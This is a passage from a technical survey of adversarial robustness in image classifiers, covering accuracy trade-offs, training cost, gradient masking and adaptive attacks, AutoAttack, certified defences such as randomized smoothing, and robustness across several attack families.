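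The distances also concern only images in the dataset, and a permitted alteration can produce a picture outside it that people would label differently. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network and judged 727 of them invalid, using answers from three team members and GPT-4. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The benchmark counts that answer as an error even though it is arguably correct, so at a budget of 8/255 a small part of the conflict is real, or at least built into the test. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

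### The need for more data

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a network may fail to find it because it has too few training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied this with two classes of random data. Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. The numbers follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s in one class and the same pattern with its signs flipped in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5 added to each number.

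A learner can reach high clean accuracy from a single labelled example by using the example's numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input, the weighted sum is about 10,000 in the right direction and typically varies by 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. Most of each weight is noise, which largely cancels on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who may shift each number by 0.5 can choose the direction of each shift according to its weight, which lowers the sum by about 20,000 and reverses nearly every answer.

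Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights to a fifth. The attacker can then lower the sum by only about 5,800. That leaves about 4,200, with a typical variation of 700, so nearly every answer stays correct under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that in this setting no learning method can avoid the extra requirement. With d numbers per input and a budget of ε, the number of examples n needed for robustness satisfies

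c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed budget, the requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of the input's size, even though one example is always enough for clean accuracy. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, √d is about 55. This is not a forecast for real images, which are far more complicated than the random data in the proof.

Experiments on real images show the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues hardened a network on CIFAR-10, and it fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images, however, its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception. Its pixels are nearly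 all black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other removes most small alterations, and a network with this step built in needed far fewer examples to become robust.

More data may also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) found that the gap in clean accuracy between hardened and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks shrank as labelled images were added. If accuracy and robustness conflicted in the data distribution itself, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the gap should remain however many images were added.

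They also showed how training on correctly labelled alterations can make a model worse. Suppose the right answer is always the first of two input numbers, but the training data so far contain no variation in either. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data gives both numbers a weight of 0. If the next example has 1 for both numbers, and so a right answer of 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0. If the second number has more than three times the variance of the first in real inputs, the predictions get worse overall. With enough varied examples, the learner would find the true weights.

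Training images do not always need labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and the hardened network then trains on those as well. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain that this can work because checking whether an alteration changes the network's answer doesn't require knowing the right answer.

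However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple models, more data widens the gap between hardened and ordinary classifiers before it starts to shrink. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments. With very few training images, especially of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, and lowered it only once the training set was larger.

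Later CIFAR-10 results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. The large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained with synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, close to the 96.0% of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and far above the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Its robust accuracy is also much higher than that network's. Its clean accuracy is still nearly four points below that of the best unhardened model, and the gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are larger. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

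The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also varies from network to network. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), the training mix contains clean images and images altered under several budgets. Doubling the sampling weight on clean images raised a small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

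### The cost of computing

Ordinary training makes one forward pass through the network to get an answer and one backward pass to get the gradient. Training against a ten-step attack needs ten such pairs to build the altered image and an eleventh to adjust the weights, so about eleven times as many passes. The difference in arithmetic is slightly smaller, because the attack's backward passes compute gradients only for the image and not for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the work for one step of TRADES training, in units of one forward pass:

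| Operation | Ordinary training | TRADES with a ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output for the attack to compare against | – | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, forward and backward | – | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

One step of hardening thus takes about nine times as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Larger networks and datasets increase the total further. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network, which sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. By their rule of thumb, training the language model Llama 7B on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) took roughly 30 times as many.

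Single-step training avoids most of the extra computation but gives up some robustness or reliability. In the benchmark Pan used, single-step training with the weight reset beat every other fast method. Only a multi-step method with weight averaging did better, and it took several times as much computation.

### What scaling up can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. With synthetic images as good as real ones, it reduces to

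L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Making the network ten times larger reduces the first term by about 42%, and ten times more images reduce the second by about 41%. Nothing reduces the 0.48. Their conversion from loss to accuracy turns 0.48 into about 90%, which is where robust accuracy would level off with unlimited computing. With synthetic images of the quality they actually had, the limit comes out at about 84%.

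The formula indicated that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same computing budget as the previous record, a network less than a third of the size scored about one point higher. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed, although this estimate extrapolates very far beyond any experiment. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and architectures. A transformer by Wu and colleagues, which scored 1.3 points higher the following year, fits that conclusion.

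*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2%, and a tenfold larger model reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images outperformed others trained on much larger collections. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and the attacks were black-box ones such as masks, noise and changes of style. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a hardened network would resist a gradient-based attack.

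Hardening may take a smaller share of total computing as language models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computing needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Hardening a model ten times larger would thus take about four times as much computing, while its original training would take at least ten times as much. But this estimate assumes a fixed attack, and Canale notes that in the original experiments, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did.

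### Attacks that transfer from hardened models

Hardening one model can also make other models easier to attack, because an attacker can use it as a substitute for a target whose weights are secret. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested which substitutes work best. They hardened 36 ImageNet architectures, then used four small ones as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in a hardened and an ordinary version. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 altered images:

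| Substitute | Hardened target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Images built on hardened substitutes did more damage to both kinds of target, by about 6 points for ordinary targets and 35 points for hardened ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened models learn to recognise whole objects and their parts, which many models rely on, while ordinary models depend more on textures specific to each model. They support this with maps of the image regions that influenced some of the models' answers.

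The 13.16% figure overstates the danger to a well-hardened target. Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of up to 2/255 but attacked them with changes of up to 16/255, eight times as large. A direct attack at 5/255 already reduced most of the hardened models to around 10% accuracy or less. But the transfer test of Mądry and colleagues showed the same pattern with changes no larger than those the target was hardened against. Publishing the weights of a hardened model therefore gives attackers a better substitute, particularly against other hardened models.

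## Stronger attack algorithms and the defences they break

A better search for adversarial images can lower a network's measured robust accuracy without any change to the network or the threat model. Some defences have lost only a percentage point or two this way, while others have lost all their reported robustness. The drop is small if the older search failed because few damaging images existed within the perturbation budget, and large if it failed because the defence had made them hard to find.

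### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

Most white-box attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, the attack fails, even though images that fool the network still exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding is a simple example. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Moving a value from 0.62 to 0.63 has no effect, because both round to 0.6, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The network then receives a change of 0.1, about three times what the attacker put in. (MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white images, is an exception.)

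Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, and seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the original papers' threat models.

Some of these defences contained a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which the attack cut to 30%. RobustBench's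 later test of MeanSparse used the same kind of substitution.

Other defences relied on randomness. One resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed on one run might be wrong for the next. Its inventors had called an attack that covers all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of those choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

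A very long computation can also hinder gradient-based attacks, because gradients that pass through so many operations can shrink to almost nothing. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. An attack that used a simple substitute for this whole process when computing gradients reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

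Networks can also learn to mask their gradients without anyone intending it, as in the sudden collapse of single-step adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues list several checks that can reveal masking from a paper's own results. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights at least as well as one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find damaging images that a gradient search has missed. Allowing larger changes should help the attacker, and with no limit every attack should succeed. Mądry and colleagues give an extreme example from earlier work, a reported accuracy of 70% when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.7. With more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so the attack in that test must have been weak. Thermometer encoding also failed one of the checks, since images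 built on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack using its own weights left it at 80%.

### Defences that had already passed an adaptive test

One remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, designed specifically for that defence using knowledge of how it works. Almost no papers on new defences did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated them all. Most added no robustness. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but often the researchers had reused one that worked against an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

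K-winners-take-all was designed to destroy gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest values, here the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. Even a very small change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, and an attacker can't use the gradient on one flat stretch to predict the loss on the next. The original tests used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and images transferred from other networks, and the reported robust accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

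Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps and shows the general direction in which the loss increases. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% and 0.16%. The defence had therefore cancelled the benefit of adversarial training. It had probably weakened the attack used in training as much as the one used in the test, so the network was never trained on the images it needed.

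Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect altered images. It added random noise to each input and checked whether the network's scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary picture. This works on standard attacks, which tend to produce images that are either very close to a decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence. The paper claimed the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some clean images by mistake.

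One defence appeared strong largely because its last operation made gradients numerically unstable. The operation took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which in theory leaves the score unchanged. Deleting this operation was enough to break the defence.

None of these attacks would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to work out how each defence affects the search for adversarial examples.

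Researchers have continued to find gradient masking since then. In a review of the field, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. One is purification, in which a diffusion model cleans each image before classification. Its robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. The other is TRADES, which Li and colleagues found can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve defences for language models, most of them with a success rate above 90%.

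### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill and time, and the people who usually do it are the defence's inventors, who would rather see it fail. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without making choices. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes its four components:

- **PGD with an automatic step size.** It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best image so far.
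- **The same search with a different objective**, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four algorithms fools the network. This is the same worst-case rule as union accuracy, but applied to algorithms within one attack family.

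The second component exists because the usual loss can hide its own gradient. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 200 and the only other class a score of 0. The usual loss converts scores to probabilities, and the wrong class gets about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero as well. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but the wrong class now has a probability of 12% and the attack can proceed. Croce and Hein's objective avoids the problem by using a ratio of score differences:

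−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Scores of 6, 4 and 1, with the first one correct, give −2/5, or −0.4, and so do scores of 600, 400 and 100. (The version aimed at one target class has a slightly different denominator.)

The new objective mattered more than the automatic step size. Averaged over the l-infinity networks, a good version of PGD with fixed steps left 54.8% robust accuracy. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.0%, and the new objective lowered it to 48.5%.

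The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks against each component. The networks are that of Mądry and colleagues, one with k-winners-take-all, and one each with the defences of Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
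| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| K-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient searches give results within half a point of each other, and the random search does worse, as expected, because it has less information. The other rows look very different. On Pang's network, one gradient search almost never succeeds and another always does. On k-winners-take-all, the random search beats every gradient search, which is a sign of masking.

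Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks and nine results for randomized ones. AutoAttack lowered the reported figure by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49, and by more than 30 points for eight. It also lowered all nine figures for randomized defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Fixed settings prevent anyone from making a defence look good, deliberately or accidentally, by choosing a poor step size or too few steps. They also make results from different papers comparable. However, AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it is testing. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy, whereas the attack designed for that defence left a similar network with 0.16%. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence is weak, but high accuracy is strong evidence of robustness only if the defence has no component that could interfere with the search.

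AutoAttack has held up well against defences without such a component. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled larger sets of attacks using 17 hardened networks and tried them on 13 others. At the standard l-infinity budgets, their best set was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack. Under l2 it was stronger, by 1.5 points on average and by almost five for one ImageNet network. All their attacks use gradients, so they would not expose a defence that masks its gradients. Scionis and colleagues also object to testing at a single budget. When they varied the l2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

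However, Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The attack targets cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and misdirects the search.

### What to replace and what to re-measure

The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues have lost very little accuracy under these stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.8 points below the original PGD figure, though Croce and Hein count a drop of three points from a reported figure of 47.04%. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.50%. Before AutoAttack, Athalye and colleagues had tried to break the CIFAR-10 network and could not push its accuracy below what its paper claimed. TRADES lost 3.4 points under AutoAttack, and most of that loss may simply be due to a more thorough search.

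When someone discovers a better attack algorithm, the owner of a network like these only has to measure its robustness again. If the new figure is too low for the intended use, the owner needs a more robust network, but that was already true before the attack was discovered.

If a new attack cuts a defence's accuracy to that of an unhardened network, the defence should be discarded. Retraining it on the new attack's images while keeping the part that masks gradients is a poor repair, because the search for adversarial images during training is subject to the same masking as the search in the test. If the training search fails, the network learns from images that are not very damaging. For example, adversarial training with a weak search left the thermometer-encoded network at 30% accuracy, against 47% for Mądry's network without the encoding.

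Many defences add something to adversarial training, and it is sensible to remove the addition and keep the training. PixelDefend did not improve an adversarially trained classifier, and MeanSparse slightly weakened the network it was built on. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such defences are less robust than adversarial training alone. Before paying for an addition, buyers should therefore ask how accurate the network is with and without it, under an attack that takes the addition into account.

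### Proofs in place of searches

A certified defence proves that no alteration within the budget changes the classifier's answer, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have such a proof. Exact methods can determine for every image whether an alteration within the budget would change the answer, but as of 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Most certification methods are therefore conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe.

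Randomized smoothing works with a classifier of any size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every alteration with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

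σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

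The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "dog", the one whose "dog" share falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, so it brings the centre to the boundary and leaves "dog" with 50%. After any shorter shift, "dog" still has a majority, whichever algorithm the attacker used to find the shift.

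A shift of 0.70 would leave the worst classifier with 45% "dog", and the answer would change. The actual classifier may well be better, but the two probabilities aren't enough to establish that. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from those probabilities alone.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog", the true share is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Large radii need many more samples. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of four times σ at that confidence takes about 100,000 copies of a single image. The paper warns that the guarantee also requires sound random numbers, which gives an attacker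 a reason to target the random number generator.

More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

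With a radius of 1.0, the attacker can change one pixel by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by eight steps each. None of these radii covers the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet, which is 4/255. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture by that amount gives an l2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

Interval bound propagation suits l-infinity budgets better. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, suppose a tiny network has inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.1. One internal unit computes a + b, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1. Another computes a − b and replaces negative results with zero, so it lies between 0 and 0.3. The final score is the first unit minus the second minus 0.5, and a positive score means "cat". The lowest score the ranges allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1,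 so the method can't certify "cat".

But "cat" is safe here. The first unit is lowest when a and b are both small, and the second is highest when a is large and b is small. These conditions can't both hold, and the true minimum is 0.1. Interval bounds ignore such dependencies between units, and the error can grow from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, addressed this by adding the bounds to the training loss. The network then learns weights that make the bounds tight, whereas the bounds for an ordinary network would be very loose.

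A newer line of work limits how much an alteration to the input can change the network's output. If a two-class network's score changes by at most K times the l2 length of the alteration, an input with a score of s keeps its class under any alteration within a radius of s/K. K is at most the product of the limits for the individual layers, but that product can be too large to be useful. With ten layers that may each double a change, K could be 1,024, and a score of 3 would certify a radius of only 0.003. If no layer can enlarge a change, K is 1 and the radius is 3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate requires only a single pass through the network and no sampling.

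Until recently, most of these networks had fewer than 32 million weights, and they did badly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion weights. They train matrices that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, and mix information across the picture by shifting values to neighbouring positions. They report the best certified accuracies so far for this kind of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a gain of up to 8% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1. Accuracy was still rising with size in their largest models.

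Certified accuracy has generally been lower than the accuracy that adversarially trained networks appear to keep under attack, at least for large budgets on colour photographs. Brau and colleagues describe the gap as narrowing, and on MNIST it has almost closed. The most resistant MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests was trained for certification and has a proven accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, so no future attack at this budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than about 0.6 points.

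A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has bugs, and Talluri mentions that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verification tools. If a certificate is correct, no attack within the budget can succeed, however good the search, so a new algorithm never requires retraining. But the budget can be very narrow. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by three steps out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change with an l2 length of 0.65. That is outside the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example, so the certificate doesn't cover the classifier's output for the brightened image.

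## New attack families and why protection does not carry over

A network hardened against one attack family can still be almost defenceless against another. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the first section, for example, resisted most l2 attacks but almost no slight warps. Its training had worked as intended, but it included no warped images, and even a slight warp usually changes an image by far more than the l2 budget allows.

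### What each family allows

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues list most of the main attack families for images. The families differ in what the attacker may change and what the budget limits.

| Family | What the attacker changes | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Every colour value | The largest single change |
| l2 | Colour values | The straight-line length of the change |
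| l1 | Colour values, usually only a few | The sum of all the changes |
| Rotation and translation | The position of the whole picture | The angle and the distance |
| Spatial warps (StAdv, elastic) | The position of each pixel | How far pixels move |
| Colour shifts (ReColor) | The rule that turns old colours into new ones | How far colours move |
| JPEG | The numbers stored in the compressed image | The size of the changes to those numbers |
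| Patches | Anything inside a small region | The size of the region |
| Weather and overlays | Snow, fog or shapes drawn over the picture | Their intensity |
| Perceptual (LPIPS) | Colour values | The change in a trained network's internal activations |

StAdv gives every pixel a small arrow that shows how far to move it. The attacker looks for the set of arrows f that minimises

ℓ_adv(x, f) + τ · ℓ_flow(f),

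where ℓ_adv is low when the network misclassifies the warped image, ℓ_flow is high when neighbouring pixels move in different ways, and τ sets the balance between the two. ReColor works the same way, except that f assigns a new colour to each old one, so that all the greens in a picture might become slightly bluer.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) describes a snow attack that scatters flakes over a picture. It then uses ordinary PGD to adjust the intensity of each flake instead of the picture's colour values.

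Few image changes are both small warps and small pixel changes. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by 255 steps, about 32 times the usual l-infinity budget of eight. Conversely, an l-infinity attacker can add faint noise to a plain white wall, but no warp can, because moving white pixels leaves the wall white.

A classifier can be stable under one kind of change and unstable under another. Suppose, for example, that every picture is a row of 1,000 brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In class A, position 500 is white and the other values vary widely around an average of 0.51. In class B, position 500 is black and the other values average 0.49.

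One classifier uses only pixel 500 of a 1,000-pixel image and outputs "A" if its value is above 0.5. If that pixel is white (1.0), noise of up to 8/255 can lower it only to 0.97, so the output stays "A". But if the attacker shifts the image by one pixel, position 500 holds a neighbour's value, which might be 0.3, and the output becomes "B". Another classifier applies the same threshold to the average of all 1,000 pixels. Shifting the image hardly changes the average, but the noise can lower it from 0.51 to 0.48, which changes the output.

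Training against noise favours using the single position, while training against shifts favours using the average. If the other values are never close to black or white, a rule that uses the black or white value found within a few places of position 500 can resist both attacks. If the other values are often close to black or white, this rule fails because it picks up the wrong ones.

### When two families conflict

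Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no better rule exists. They used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example, there were 10,000 weak features, and an l-infinity attacker could reverse them by shifting each by 0.06. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can't do that, because the shifts add up to 600, but it can use the whole budget to change the strong feature from +1 to −1.

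No classifier can tell an input of class +1 after the l-infinity attack from an input of class −1 after the l1 attack, because in both, the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak features look like class −1. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% under the l-infinity attack and 0% under l1, while one that uses only the weak features gets almost the reverse. The average of the two accuracies can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could get by always answering "+1".

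Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same conflict between l-infinity noise and small rotations or translations. They arranged the features in a grid, like pixels. A translation of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 places, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. With N possible places, the average error under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

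These proofs assume budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh show that with other budgets, a nonlinear classifier can sometimes resist both l-infinity and l1 changes. They also caution that their data are much simpler than real images. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how strongly two families conflict in practice.

### Training on several families at once

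If the defender knows which families to expect, the obvious approach is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh attack each training image once per family and combine the resulting losses L₁ to Lₙ in one of two ways:

average: (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n
maximum: max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

The average objective trains on every altered version of the image. The maximum objective trains only on the most damaging one, which matches how union accuracy is measured. Both were tested on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255, which is enough to change about eight colour values across their full range.

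| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, maximum | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two defences did not conflict, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. Joint training came within about five points of that, with no real loss of clean accuracy compared with the specialists. For l-infinity noise combined with rotations and translations, the specialists had union accuracies of 8.7% and 0.0%, and the joint network had 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%. So the conflict was much milder on real photographs than in the proofs. Both joint networks in the table classified every altered training image correctly, so their errors came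 from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

MNIST's handwritten digits were harder. Networks trained separately against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against those attacks respectively, but the best joint network had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Gradient masking was part of the cause. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the networks learned to largely ignore values below 0.3, the l-infinity budget. An l2 attacker can push a few pixels past 0.3, but below that point the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to choose. A network hardened only against l-infinity kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD, but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Joint training with PGD misses the same weakness, so it rewards a network for masking its gradients.

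Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who combine families. When the attacker could mix a smaller rotation or translation with less noise, the joint CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 noise lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Computing time is another obstacle, because attacking each image three ways takes about three times as long as attacking it once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) replaces the separate searches with a single search that, at every step, tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Other methods use only one attack per image. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes one that picks the attack at random with fixed probabilities, and a later one, E-AT, that favours the attacks the network currently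 resists least. According to the paper, E-AT still takes a lot of computation when there are many attack types.

Recent improvements have been small. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, it raised union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods to 18.23%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, union accuracy rose from 37.52% to 39.65%. *S2O* (2026) also reports higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

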